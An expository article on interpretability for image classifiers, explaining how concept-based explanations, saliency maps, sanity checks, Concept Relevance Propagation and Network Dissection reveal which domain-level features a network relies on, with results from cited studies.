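# Identifying the concepts an image classifier relies on: domain-level features as a goal of interpretability

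## What does it mean to name the features an image classifier relies on?

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a label from a fixed list, such as "zebra" or "moderate retinopathy". Most current classifiers are neural networks, whose behaviour comes from millions of numbers that a training procedure adjusts using labelled examples. Nobody writes the rules for choosing a label, so anyone who wants to know why a picture received its label has to investigate afterwards. Interpretability research develops methods for doing this.

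One way to name a feature is to name a property of what the picture shows, such as the stripes on an animal, a microaneurysm (a tiny bulge in a blood vessel of the retina), or the ruler that a dermatologist laid beside a mole. Researchers usually call such a property a concept. "Domain-level feature" means the same thing, but makes it explicit that the property is described in the vocabulary of people who know the subject, rather than in terms of pixels or positions inside the network.

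### From picture to label

A colour photograph enters the network as a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel, which makes 150,528 numbers at the common size of 224 by 224 pixels. The network passes these numbers through a sequence of layers, each made of neurons. *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (Montavon, Samek and Müller, 2017) describes a neuron as taking a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs and applying a simple nonlinear function to it. The result is the neuron's activation for that picture. Training adjusts the weights.

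In a convolutional network, many neurons in a layer apply the same weights at different positions in the image. Together these neurons form a channel, and their activations form a grid with high values wherever the channel's pattern occurs. "Unit" can mean either a single neuron or a channel.

The last layer has one neuron per class. Its output is the logit, a raw score $h_k$ for class $k$, and a standard formula turns the logits into probabilities:

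$$p_k = \frac{e^{h_k}}{\sum_j e^{h_j}}$$

The class with the highest probability becomes the label. "Why zebra?" therefore means: what about this picture pushed the zebra logit above the others?

A classifier's input and output are easy to read, and *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* suggests that this is why so much research has dealt with the input and output layers. The layers between them are harder to read. A layer $l$ with $m$ neurons turns a picture $x$ into a list of $m$ activations, $f_l(x)$, which is a point in an $m$-dimensional space. A direction in that space is a list of $m$ weights, $v$, and the weighted sum $v \cdot f_l(x)$ measures how far the picture lies along it. A single neuron is the special case in which one weight is 1 and the rest are 0. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) points out that some of the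 infinitely many other directions may be interpretable even where the single neurons are not.

### Three answers to "why zebra?"

Suppose a classifier correctly labels a photograph of a zebra in dry grass, and someone asks why. One possible answer is a saliency map, a heat map of how much each part of the image mattered, which highlights the animal's flank. Another is that channel 212 in a late layer had an unusually high activation. A third is that the classifier relied on the stripes.

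We can then show the same person a new photograph of a brown horse in a striped blanket and ask her to predict its zebra score.

The heat map doesn't show which property of the flank mattered. The flank had stripes, but also strong contrast, short hair and the curve of a belly, and any of these might have counted. She can predict that covering the original zebra's flank would lower the score, but not much about the horse. Knowing the channel helps her only if she runs the new picture through the network and reads off the activation, and then she could read off the label instead. To predict without running the network, she would need to know what sort of picture raises channel 212, which is again a description in terms of pictures. If the answer was "stripes", she can look at the blanket and predict that it will raise the horse's zebra score. If she is wrong, perhaps because only stripes on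 bare skin count, she knows that the answer needs correcting.

*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) used this kind of prediction to test saliency maps. Its 1,150 online participants studied five images with the classifier's predictions, and some participants also saw heat maps. They then predicted the classifier's output on seven new images without any explanation, and repeated the whole procedure twice. In one task, the classifier separated huskies from wolves by whether the background was snow or grass. After the last round of training, participants without maps predicted its output correctly 62.9% of the time, compared with 84.1% for those who had trained with Grad-CAM, a common heat-map method. Maps also helped, by a smaller margin, with leaves from two plant families. With kit foxes and red foxes, none of the six methods gave a significant improvement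 over no explanation.

In the husky task, the maps highlighted the background, and participants supplied the concept themselves, since snow is easy to name. In the fox task, the highlighted regions looked much alike in both species, and Colin and colleagues suspect that people lacked information about what in those regions mattered to the classifier. Their evidence is a correlation across three datasets, and they tested no explanations that named concepts. They also cite an earlier experiment, on synthetic images with a known bias, in which concept-based explanations did not help people find the attribute causing the bias. Naming a concept might help people with the foxes, but these results don't show that it would.

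### The full form of a claim

The claim "the network uses stripes" is too incomplete to check. A complete claim states that classifier *f* relies on concept *C* for class *k* to some degree, over a stated population of images. "Relies" means that changing the concept while holding everything else fixed changes the output. This is a stronger condition than the concept being detectable in the activations.

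Measurements by Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, show why each part is needed. They degraded one kind of visual information at a time and measured how much of the original accuracy remained. They disrupted local shape by cutting each picture into a 6 by 6 grid and shuffling the pieces, reduced texture with a smoothing filter that mostly preserves edges, and removed colour by converting the picture to greyscale. Twenty people did the same task. ResNet50 is a widely used convolutional network, and CLIP is a model that learned from pictures paired with text.

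| Share of original accuracy that survives | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet50, basic training | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet50, modern training | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| CLIP | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

The two ResNet50 rows have the same architecture but were trained differently, and one keeps more than twice as much of its accuracy as the other when local shape is removed. A general claim about "convolutional networks" would hide this difference. Networks can differ even when they share training data. In *Expert-Informed, User-Centric Explanations for Machine Learning*, Pazzani, Soltani and colleagues (2022) trained two networks on the same bird photographs, changing only the random starting weights. For the same picture, each network's heat map highlighted just one of the two field marks that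 birdwatchers use, and the two maps highlighted different marks. This is a single example, but it is enough to show that we can't assume all bird classifiers rely on the same features.

The concept being named may itself be vague. A 2019 paper by Robert Geirhos and colleagues reported that networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, favour texture over shape. Its test images combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. Burgert and colleagues object that the "texture" half also carried colour and pieces of contour, so a preference for it could have been a preference for any of these. Their own categories are open to the same doubt. In their checks, the edge-preserving filter left about 52% of their texture measure intact, while shuffling left only about 18% of their shape measure. Some of the gap between the table's first two columns may therefore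 arise because texture was suppressed less than shape. Strictly, the first column shows the effect of removing whatever a 6 by 6 shuffle destroys, and Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that no such transformation isolates a feature perfectly.

A finding about which features a classifier relies on can be useless if it leaves out the class. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) examined a network that grades diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from 0 (none) to 4 (the most advanced stage). For grade 4, the network was sensitive to the signs that doctors use for that grade. For grade 1, it was also sensitive to aneurysms that doctors treat as evidence of a higher grade, and it often mistook grade 1 for grade 2. The statement "the network relies on aneurysms" would be true, but it would hide this error because it doesn't mention the grade.

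The results also depend on the population of images tested. Burgert and colleagues selected most of the images behind the table because a ResNet50 had classified them with high confidence, so the percentages describe easy images. Difficult ones might give a different profile. The same study includes a dataset of greyscale chest X-rays, where removing colour has no effect because there is none to remove. That result doesn't show whether the network would rely on colour if the images had it. When the team trained ResNet50s for other fields, colour mattered more for most of the medical datasets, and texture mattered most for aerial and satellite images. However, each dataset had its own network, so both the classifier and the population differ in these comparisons.

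A claim that a classifier relies on a feature needs to say how much, because nearly every feature has some effect. The basic ResNet50 loses about 8% of its accuracy without colour and 72% without local shape, yet "relies on" describes both. The claim also needs to say how reliance is measured. One measure is the accuracy that remains after the feature is removed. Kim and colleagues use the fraction of a class's images for which moving the network's internal activations slightly towards the concept raises the class's logit. That fraction ignores the size of the rise, so a concept that adds a trivial amount in every image gets the maximum score. Scores from the two measures shouldn't be compared with each other.

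### How researchers have stated the goal

Researchers have asked for explanations in human terms for years without agreeing on which terms. Montavon and colleagues define an interpretation as a mapping of an abstract concept "into a domain that the human can make sense of", and an explanation as the collection of features in that domain that contributed to a particular decision. Their examples of domains are arrays of pixels and sequences of words, which a person can look at or read, rather than fields of expertise. Their "abstract concept" is typically the predicted class, such as zebra, rather than a property such as stripes. By this definition, the heat map of the zebra is already a full explanation.

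Zhang, Tiňo and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey on Neural Network Interpretability*, define interpretability as the ability to give a human explanations in understandable terms. These terms should come from domain knowledge about the task, or from common knowledge where that is enough. For images, they list patches, colours, materials, textures, parts, objects and scenes. They regard a saliency map as incomplete because the viewer has to supply the explanation ("it chose this label because of that part") and hope that the part corresponds to something meaningful. Their ideal explanation is a set of if-then rules. Naming a feature the classifier relies on falls short of this, because someone who knows that stripes raise the zebra score still doesn't know the rule for combining stripes with hooves and a mane.

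Kim and colleagues put the problem mathematically. The model's state lives in a vector space $E_m$, whose basis vectors correspond to things like pixel values and neuron activations. People think in another space, $E_h$, whose basis vectors stand for an unknown set of human concepts. An interpretation is a function

$$g: E_m \rightarrow E_h$$

and they accept from the start that $g$ may fail for some inputs and will never cover every human concept. In practice an analyst supplies the concepts one at a time, each as a set of example pictures, from which the method learns a direction in a layer (a concept activation vector). This has a consequence that is easy to forget when reading the results: a concept that nobody thought to supply cannot appear in them.

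After several years of reading radiology and ophthalmology journals and bird guides, Pazzani's team had never seen a heat map used to explain an image, except in articles about deep learning. Experts use arrows and labels instead. One birder they interviewed identified a Bell's vireo by its faint "spectacles", its weak wing bars, and its legs, which are thicker than a warbler's, and he circled each part as he described it. The team concludes that an explanation should name the relevant features as well as show where they are. They propose a Turing test in which a system succeeds if people cannot distinguish its explanations from an expert's.

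That test is a poor fit for claims about reliance. Pazzani and colleagues would report both field marks to users who care more about telling the birds apart than about how a particular network operates. This is sensible advice on birds, but it is half wrong as an account of either of the two networks, since each used only one mark. It would still pass the test, and more easily because it is what an expert would have written.

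*Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control*, a 2026 research agenda by Barez from the University of Oxford, calls for explanations that use expert vocabulary and are faithful to the model. Reporting that "neuron 4567 activated" doesn't help a doctor, so the agenda proposes translating each internal component into a human concept, translating that concept into a term from the field ("numerical magnitude" becomes "patient age"), and then ranking the factors by their causal influence. It tests an explanation by checking that changing the factors described as important changes the output as predicted, and that experts who read the explanation catch more of the model's mistakes. Barez counts an explanation that persuades a doctor of a wrong answer as a failure. The agenda has no results yet and mostly concerns language models, but both checks apply equally well to image classifiers.

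### Who needs the answer

A specialist checking a model can use a concept directly because it is already in her vocabulary. The doctor who reviewed Kim and colleagues' retinopathy results said she would like to tell the model to give less weight to aneurysms in grade 1 cases. She could not have said anything comparable about a list of activations.

Developers often look for shortcuts, which are features that predict the label in the training data but aren't what the task is about, such as snow behind wolves. In two widely used photo classifiers, Kim and colleagues found that the concept "female" was highly relevant to the class "apron", although gender was not among the labels. Having a name for the concept helps a developer choose the next step, which might be to collect pictures of men in aprons and see whether the error rate goes up.

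Scientists and students want to learn about the world from the classifier, and the form of the explanation matters to them. Pazzani and colleagues had 336 undergraduates learn to tell similar bird species apart. Those who saw labelled arrows needed fewer trials than those who saw heat maps. The heat maps were no better than no explanation, even though the researchers had drawn them by hand over the correct features. People also made the arrows, so the experiment shows that naming the feature is useful but did not test whether any method can extract the name from a network.

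A network may outperform older models because it has found a shortcut, so Zhang and colleagues are too quick to argue that such a network must have found some unknown knowledge. If a classifier that sorts leaves into two plant families relies on a certain pattern of veins, that is a fact about the classifier. A botanist still has to look at more leaves to find out whether the pattern separates the families.

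## Why does a map of important regions not name the feature?

The colours of a saliency map mean different things depending on the method that produced them. Three common methods are the pixel gradient, Grad-CAM and layer-wise relevance propagation, and all three work on an already trained network.

### How the maps are made

The pixel gradient is the simplest. For the logit $h_k$ of class $k$ and the pixel at position $(a,b)$, it is

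$$\frac{\partial h_k(x)}{\partial x_{a,b}}$$

which is the rate at which the logit would change if that pixel changed very slightly. In a purely linear model this is just the pixel's weight, as Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out. In a deep network it differs from picture to picture, and the map tends to look like noise.

Several variants try to make the gradient map clearer. Integrated Gradients adds up the gradients along a path from a blank picture to the real one, then multiplies the total by the difference between the two pictures. SmoothGrad averages the maps for many noisy copies of the picture. Guided Backpropagation sets negative values to zero while working backwards through the network, which makes the maps crisper and more convincing to look at.

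Grad-CAM starts from the channels of the last convolutional layer. Let $A^c_{ij}$ be the activation of channel $c$ at grid position $(i,j)$, and let $Z$ be the number of positions. Each channel gets a weight, and the map is the weighted sum of the channels' grids:

$$\alpha_c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial h_k}{\partial A^c_{ij}} \qquad\qquad \text{map} = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_c \alpha_c A^c\Big)$$

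A channel's weight is large if more activity in that channel would raise the logit. ReLU replaces negative values with zero. The software then stretches the resulting small grid to the size of the picture, so Grad-CAM maps are coarse. A 14 by 14 grid on a picture 448 pixels wide gives one value for every block of 32 by 32 pixels.

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) takes the logit itself and divides it among the pixels. It begins at the output and works backwards. Suppose neuron $j$ has already received a relevance $R_j$. Its input $i$ contributed $z_{ij} = a_i w_{ij}$ (activation times weight) to the neuron's weighted sum $z_j$, so it gets the same fraction of the relevance:

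$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{z_{ij}}{z_j} R_j \qquad\qquad R_i = \sum_j R_{i \leftarrow j}$$

If a neuron has a relevance of 6 and its two inputs contributed 2 and 1, LRP assigns them relevances of 4 and 2. The total stays the same from layer to layer, so the pixels' relevances add up to the original score. LRP divides up the score the network produced, whereas the gradient describes how a small change in the input would affect that score.

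### One region, several features

All three methods end with one number per pixel, the total for whatever the network computed from it, so the zebra's heat map couldn't separate the stripes from everything else on the flank. This loss of information is visible in Grad-CAM's formula, which adds up the channels and keeps only the sum.

In *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) examine a network that estimates people's ages from photographs. It put three people in the age groups 3–7, 25–32 and 60 or over, and all three maps highlighted the eyes. After examining the channels involved, the researchers concluded that the network had relied on large irises and round eyes for the child, more visible white of the eye and prominent eyebrows for the second person, and heavy wrinkles, pronounced tear sacs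 and a large nose for the third. These descriptions are the researchers' interpretations, but none of them could have come from the maps alone.

The second example is a Northern Flicker, a woodpecker with a black eye and a red stripe on its head. The map highlighted the head, but it does not show whether the colour of the eye and stripe mattered, their shape, or both, or how much they mattered compared with the feathers. The maps for this network almost always highlighted the head or upper body, whatever the species, so "it relied on the head" explains little about how the network distinguishes a flicker from other birds.

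### A feature with a place of its own

A map can be enough to identify the feature when nothing else relevant is in the same part of the picture. The best-known case comes from *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019), which compared two classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a set of 9,963 photographs. One was a deep neural network, and the other used Fisher vectors, an older technique that summarises statistics of small image patches. Both recognised horses well. LRP maps for the neural network highlighted the horse and rider, while those for the Fisher-vector classifier highlighted the lower left corner, where some photographs had a small tag naming their source. About a fifth of the horse pictures had one, and apparently nobody had noticed.

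Lapuschkin and colleagues then tested the idea by editing the pictures. Cutting out the tag greatly weakened the Fisher-vector classifier's "horse" decision but barely changed the neural network's. Pasting the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed the Fisher-vector classifier's answer from "car" to "horse". These edits confirmed the guess drawn from the map. We still don't know whether the classifier responded to the letters or to a patch of small high-contrast marks, but the difference doesn't matter for repairing the dataset.

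The same study shows how easily people can miss such a feature. The neural network also had a shortcut, for aeroplanes. It accepted only square pictures, so the software padded the edges of the others, and the padding around aeroplanes was mostly plain blue. The researchers inspected maps for all 20 classes by hand without noticing the shortcut. They found it only after a program grouped the maps by similarity, a procedure they call spectral relevance analysis. They then confirmed it by changing the padding, which strongly affected the output. Perhaps they had missed it because highlighted sky around an aeroplane looks natural.

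Kim and colleagues tested more systematically whether people can identify a feature from a map when the feature occupies its own part of the image. They collected pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers and wrote a caption at the bottom of each. In one version of the dataset, the caption was always right. In the others, each caption had a fixed chance, up to 100%, of being replaced by a random word. They trained four networks, each at a different noise level. A network could therefore learn to use the picture, the caption or both.

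To find out which, they tested the networks on pictures without captions. If accuracy stayed high, they took this to mean that the network had used the picture. By this standard, all four networks used the picture more than the caption for cabs. For cucumbers, accuracy without captions rose as the captions in the training data became less reliable. The researchers then computed the same kind of concept scores as for retinopathy, with one concept for the picture and one for the caption. These scores followed the same pattern. The picture concept scored high for cabs in all four networks, and its score for cucumbers was higher when the training captions were less reliable.

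Fifty people recruited online judged Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad saliency maps for two of the networks, those with 0% and 100% noise. Each person worked on one network and did six tasks, one for each combination of class and map type. In each task they saw four pictures with their maps, rated the importance of the picture and of the caption on ten-point scales, and rated their confidence on a five-point scale. Together they rated 120 different maps.

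People identified the more important concept from the maps 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In more than half of the conditions, people either saw no significant difference between the two concepts or picked the wrong one. Whenever one type of map led to the right answer, the other type did not. People were about as likely to be very confident when wrong as when right.

This is a poor result for the maps, since a caption at the bottom of a picture should be as easy to locate as a tag in the corner. But Kim and colleagues say the standard of comparison is only approximate. High accuracy without captions shows that the picture was sufficient, but the caption may still have added a lot when it was there. For cabs at 0% noise, people thought the caption mattered more, and they may have been partly right. The standard is firmer at 100% noise, because the caption never helped to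 predict the label, and people saw no difference there. The comparison with concept scores is also uneven, because the researchers checked the scores directly against the networks' accuracy and never asked people to interpret them.

### Does the map depend on the classifier at all?

One possible reason for the 52% is that some maps mostly highlight edges in the image. Text has many sharp edges, so these maps will highlight a caption whether or not the network uses it.

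Adebayo and colleagues devised two tests for this. In the first, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from output to input, and redrew the map after each step. For Inception v3, a network trained on ImageNet, this took 17 steps. By the last step, nothing the network had learned was left, so a map that still looks the same can't show what the network learned. In the second test, they shuffled the labels of the training pictures and trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. Such a network does no better than chance on new pictures, so its maps ought to differ from those of a network trained on the true labels.

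The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Guided Backpropagation and its combination with Grad-CAM failed. Guided Backpropagation's maps barely changed as the weights were randomized, and for a network trained on shuffled labels they still marked most of a handwritten digit as important. Integrated Gradients had mixed results. The pattern of positive and negative values changed almost at once, but the outline of a bird remained visible after several blocks of layers had been randomized, so someone looking only at the outline would have noticed little change.

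Adebayo and colleagues compared the saliency maps with the output of an edge detector, a classical image-processing tool that involves no training and no classifier. The output looked strikingly similar to some of the maps, especially those from Guided Backpropagation. The researchers could explain this for a network with a single convolutional layer, where the gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the neighbouring neurons are switched on. This pattern of active neurons stays the same across a uniform surface and changes at an edge, so edges appear in the map even when the weights are random. In methods that multiply the gradient by the picture, the picture's own outlines also show through.

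Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that a method can fail these tests because of the pictures chosen. A picture from MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, contains only a digit. A random network and a trained one may both respond to the digit, and highlighting it is correct for the trained one. The two maps then agree without any fault in the method.

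They therefore built tasks for which the right map should differ from a random network's. In one, each picture placed two small photographs together, such as an espresso and a baboon, and the label depended only on the photograph from a certain group of classes. Guided Backpropagation highlighted only the espresso for the trained network, but both photographs for an untrained one. The plain gradient did the same, so this test gives no reason to prefer one method to the other. The evidence is only example maps, but they are enough to refute the claim that Guided Backpropagation never responds to what a network has learned. They also suggest that passing the test is weak evidence of a method's quality, since methods of different quality can all pass.

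Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, object to the scoring. A common measure of the similarity between two maps $A$ and $B$ contains the factor

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C_2}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C_2}$$

where $\sigma_{AB}$ is the covariance of the two maps within a small patch, $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are their variances, and $C_2$ is a small constant. If both maps are pure noise, the covariance is about zero and so is the similarity. A method that ignores the network and returns random dots would get nearly the best possible score. This favours the plain gradient, which is noisy anyway.

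They also argue that a good map should partly survive randomisation. Suppose the network has two stages, $g(\phi(x))$, and only the weights of the later stage $g$ are randomised. If $\phi$ doesn't respond to the surface of a lake, $g$ can't respond to it either, so an accurate map will leave the lake blank before and after randomisation. In the VGG-16 network, lakes, skin and grass stayed irrelevant after they randomised the upper layers. When they covered the highlighted regions with blurred patches and measured how far the classifier's score fell, Guided Backpropagation and LRP did clearly better than the plain gradient and Integrated Gradients, the reverse of the ranking from the randomisation test.

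Some of these researchers had helped to invent LRP, so they had an interest in the outcome, but the point about noise follows from the formula. The argument about intact layers explains why maps change little when only some layers are random. It is weaker against Adebayo and colleagues' most striking result, that Guided Backpropagation's maps hardly changed even when all the layers were random. Yona and Greenfeld's explanation, that even an untrained network responds to an isolated object, fits that result better. Both groups deny that the test can rank the methods, but neither defends maps that are independent of the classifier.

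*Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies the same test to HiT, an image classifier designed so that each patch's contribution can be displayed as a map. The maps changed a great deal after randomisation, and the paper takes this as a sign that the highlighted regions are "indeed what the model sees". By Binder and colleagues' argument, that conclusion is too strong, because although the result rules out a fixed edge detector, a map of random dots would have changed just as much.

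### Splitting the map by channel

Even a map that passed every test would show only where the important regions are. The strongest reply from researchers who work on maps is Concept Relevance Propagation (CRP), which Achtibat and colleagues used to interpret the age and flicker examples. CRP divides the map into parts, one for each channel, and shows pictures that illustrate what each channel responds to.

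The first step is a small change to LRP. In a chosen layer, CRP lets relevance pass backwards through the selected channel only:

$$R_{i \leftarrow j}(x \mid \theta) = \frac{z_{ij}}{z_j}\,\delta_j\,R_j(x \mid \theta)$$

Here $\theta$ lists the selected class and channel, and $\delta_j$ is 1 if neuron $j$ belongs to that channel and 0 if it doesn't. The result is a map for one class through one channel, such as "dog" through channel 274. Because LRP preserves totals, the map sums to the channel's share of the score. One can therefore rank the channels and see where in the picture each contributed.

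The most relevant channels for the flicker included one for red spots and one for black eyes, both on the head, and two for dots on the torso. The dotted texture was the most relevant feature, although the ordinary map had highlighted the head. Presumably the dots' relevance was spread thinly over many pixels, while the eye's was concentrated on a few. The brightest place in a map may not contain the feature that contributed most. The red-spot channel also contributed at a red stripe in the tail, which suggests that colour mattered there apart from the shape of the head.

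To describe a channel as "red spots", somebody has to look at examples. The usual practice is to collect the pictures that activate the channel most strongly. Achtibat and colleagues collect those in which the channel had the most relevance for a given class, a procedure they call Relevance Maximization:

$$\text{activation: } \sum_i z_i(x) \qquad\qquad \text{relevance: } \sum_i R_i(x \mid \theta)$$

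A channel's activation and its relevance can differ, because a channel can respond strongly to something without affecting the decision. Four channels in one network all activated on buttons, whether the picture showed a laptop or a remote control, but their relevance differed. For "remote control", two channels that preferred round buttons counted in favour, and one that preferred keyboard keys counted against. For "laptop", it was roughly the other way round. Choosing examples by activation would have made the channels look redundant.

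Relevance is calculated without removing any channels, so it may not predict what happens when one is removed. Achtibat and colleagues tested this on 250 pictures, using a late layer of VGG-16 that has 512 channels. For each picture, they switched off channels in order of relevance. The network's confidence had fallen by 85% on average after the 14 most relevant channels were off, and by 95% after 20. When they started with the least relevant channels instead, confidence held up until only a few channels were left. They included only pictures that the network had classified with a probability above 50%, so the result may not apply to less confident classifications. For the pictures they tested, it shows that the output depends on the channels ranked most relevant.

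They also ran a study with 125 people recruited online. They trained two classifiers on ImageNet pictures, adding a thick black border to some or all of them. For the first classifier, the border appeared only in 30 classes, so it helped predict the label. For the second, it appeared on every picture, so it didn't help. Cropping the border off the test pictures lowered the first classifier's logit by 31.2% on average and the second's by 0.3%. Each participant saw one type of explanation for 14 pictures, seven from each classifier, and said whether the border had affected each prediction. Besides the methods already described, the study included SHAP, which estimates the importance of regions by greying them out in many combinations.

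| Explanation | Correct answers | Confidence | Perceived clarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 51.7% | 77.0% | 70.7% |
| LRP | 56.6% | 74.3% | 71.8% |
| SHAP | 58.3% | 74.2% | 67.7% |
| Grad-CAM | 63.7% | 70.5% | 64.9% |
| CRP with example pictures | 80.9% | 76.1% | 64.1% |

CRP performed best by a wide margin, although people found it the least clear. With it, they recognised 89.1% of the cases in which the border mattered and 72.6% of those in which it didn't. Integrated Gradients did about as badly as it had in the caption experiment, and people were again confident in it. A border, like a caption, occupies its own part of the image, so this is further evidence that people can misread maps even under favourable conditions.

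However, the margin can't be attributed to CRP alone, because participants in the CRP group also saw a short verbal label for each concept, while the other groups saw no words. A program suggested the labels, and the researchers refined them where they thought it necessary. A label that mentions a black border makes the question much easier, and the study can't separate its effect from that of the split maps and example pictures. The participants also knew in advance which feature they were looking for. Achtibat and colleagues mention this as a matter for future work, and it matters here because naming a feature is usually hard precisely because nobody has suggested it yet.

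### From thousands of maps to ten

For a single picture in a ResNet-34, CRP produces about 8,000 maps, far more than anyone can study. *Less Is More* (Kondapaneni, Marks and colleagues, 2024) reduces them to ten with a method called Discovering Conceptual Network Explanations (DCNE).

They first keep the 300 maps with the most total relevance. Taking only the top ten would be simpler, but these tend to be near-copies that highlight the same part of the bird. Instead, they write each map as a row of pixel values, stack the rows into a matrix $M$, and approximate it as a product of two smaller matrices without negative entries:

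$$M \approx W H$$

Each of the ten rows of $H$ is a new map, and $W$ gives the amount of each new map needed to rebuild each of the original 300. Because nothing can be subtracted, the new maps tend to become separate pieces that add up, such as a wing stripe and a belly. This is called non-negative matrix factorisation.

The ten maps belong to one picture, and a wing stripe on a bird facing left doesn't line up with one on a bird facing right. To connect maps across pictures, Kondapaneni and colleagues measure how similar each new map is to each of the 300 channel maps for the same picture. Two maps from different pictures go into the same group if they resemble the maps of the same channels. Each group then stands for a feature that recurs across the class.

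They tested the method on two waxwing and three sparrow species. In 300 photographs, an annotator outlined two to four field marks per species, taken from an ornithologists' online guide. The score was the overlap between each outline and the best-matching map. All 300 channel maps together scored best on average, and DCNE came second with only ten maps. The ten most relevant channel maps scored much worse than DCNE. For each species, one or two of the groups matched a listed field mark, such as the yellow belly of the cedar waxwing.

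Some of the groups DCNE found did not match the field guide's marks. For the Bohemian waxwing, it split the white wing stripes, which the guide counts as one mark, into two. For the white-crowned sparrow, it merged the orange beak with the striped crown. The network had learned only from species names, so its training did not require it to divide a bird the way a field guide does. Another group, for the cedar waxwing, matched no listed mark, and the researchers relate it to a sentence in the guide about the birds perching at the tips of thin branches. They count this as a sensible feature, but if the network does rely on branches, the feature could equally be a shortcut.

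Overlap with an outline shows that a map is in the right place but, like an ordinary map, doesn't show which feature the network used there. A map that covers the yellow belly gets the same score whether the network used the yellow, the smoothness of the feathers or the curve of the body. Like the Turing test that Pazzani's team proposed, the overlap score measures agreement with experts rather than what the network relies on. All the methods scored badly on the cedar waxwing's white undertail, but Kondapaneni and colleagues suggest that the network doesn't detect it, in which case an accurate map should score badly.

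Both methods use channels to identify which property of a region matters, and both need each channel to have a definite meaning. Achtibat and colleagues assume, for simplicity, that every channel stands for exactly one concept. They acknowledge that several channels may share a concept and that some have no clear theme, and note that CRP could also follow groups of channels. DCNE uses channels to match features across images, which works only if a channel responds to the same kind of thing each time.

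In an example from Achtibat and colleagues, channel 361 in a late layer of a network trained on ImageNet contributed to the class "safe" by responding to the thin white lettering of a watermark. The same watermark appeared in pictures of whistles, mops and can openers. But the channel also contributed to "puma", where it responded to whiskers, and to "spider web", where it responded to the web. Someone who looked only at pictures of safes might name the channel "watermark", which would be wrong for pumas and spider webs.

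## Why does finding a neuron not settle what the classifier uses?

Researchers can reduce the risk of mislabelling a unit such as channel 361 by checking it against a large and varied set of pictures, and several methods do this automatically. How much these checks establish about a unit labelled "snow" in a scene classifier, for example, depends on what the researcher wants to claim.

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
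|---|---|
| The unit responds to snow | Over many pictures, its activation is higher where there is snow than where there isn't |
| The unit responds only to snow | The pictures that activate it, even moderately, contain snow, and nothing else they share explains the response |
| The classifier decides by means of this unit | The class scores change when somebody alters the unit's activation and leaves the rest of the network alone |

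Later layers may give almost no weight to a unit that responds to snow, even if it responds only to snow. Another unit may strongly affect the decision but respond to snow, white sand and bed linen alike, so the label "snow" doesn't tell us which of them mattered.

### Matching a unit to a concept

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, treat each unit as if it were a program for outlining a concept, and measure how well it does. They merged several annotated collections of pictures into a dataset called Broden, which covers nearly 1,200 concepts: objects, parts, scenes, materials, textures and colours. For most of them, the annotations mark exactly which pixels show the concept. The method then takes four steps:

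1. Run every picture through the network and record the unit's grid of activations.
2. Find the threshold that the unit exceeds at only 0.5% of all positions in the dataset.
3. Enlarge each grid to the size of its picture and mark the pixels that reach the threshold. For unit $k$ and picture $x$, these pixels are $M_k(x)$.
4. Compare them with the pixels $L_c(x)$ that show concept $c$, adding up the counts over the whole dataset:

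$$\mathrm{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cup L_c(x)|}$$

The score is the intersection over union, or IoU. If a unit is active on 50 pixels, the concept covers 80, and 26 pixels belong to both, the union is 50 + 80 − 26 = 104 and the score is 26/104 = 0.25. The unit gets the label of its highest-scoring concept, and it counts as a detector for that concept if the score is above 0.04.

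That cut-off is lenient, since two regions of equal size pass it if they share only 8% of their pixels. But the procedure also limits the scores of large concepts. A unit counts as active at just 0.5% of positions, so a concept that covered 10% of all pixels, as sky might, could never score much above 0.05, even with a unit that was active only on sky. Bau and colleagues found that moving the cut-off changed the number of detectors but not the order of the networks they compared. The method is therefore reasonable for comparing networks, but it doesn't reliably show that any particular label is right.

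They also asked online raters whether each label described most of the image patches that strongly activated a unit. For the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an early convolutional network, raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of the labels written by people. For the first layer, the figures were 37% and 82%. These percentages exclude every unit whose human label raters had rejected, including 62 of the 256 units in the last layer.

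*Network Dissection* can't find a concept that is missing from its dataset, and it needs pixel-level annotations. *CoSy* (2024), a method for evaluating descriptions of neurons, singles out the second restriction. Two tools from 2022 avoid these annotations. MILAN generates a phrase describing the image regions that most activate a unit. CLIP-Dissect takes a list of words, uses CLIP to score how well each word fits each image, and picks the word whose scores most closely follow the unit's activations. Both allow a much larger vocabulary, but they still only describe what the unit responds to, which doesn't establish the other two claims.

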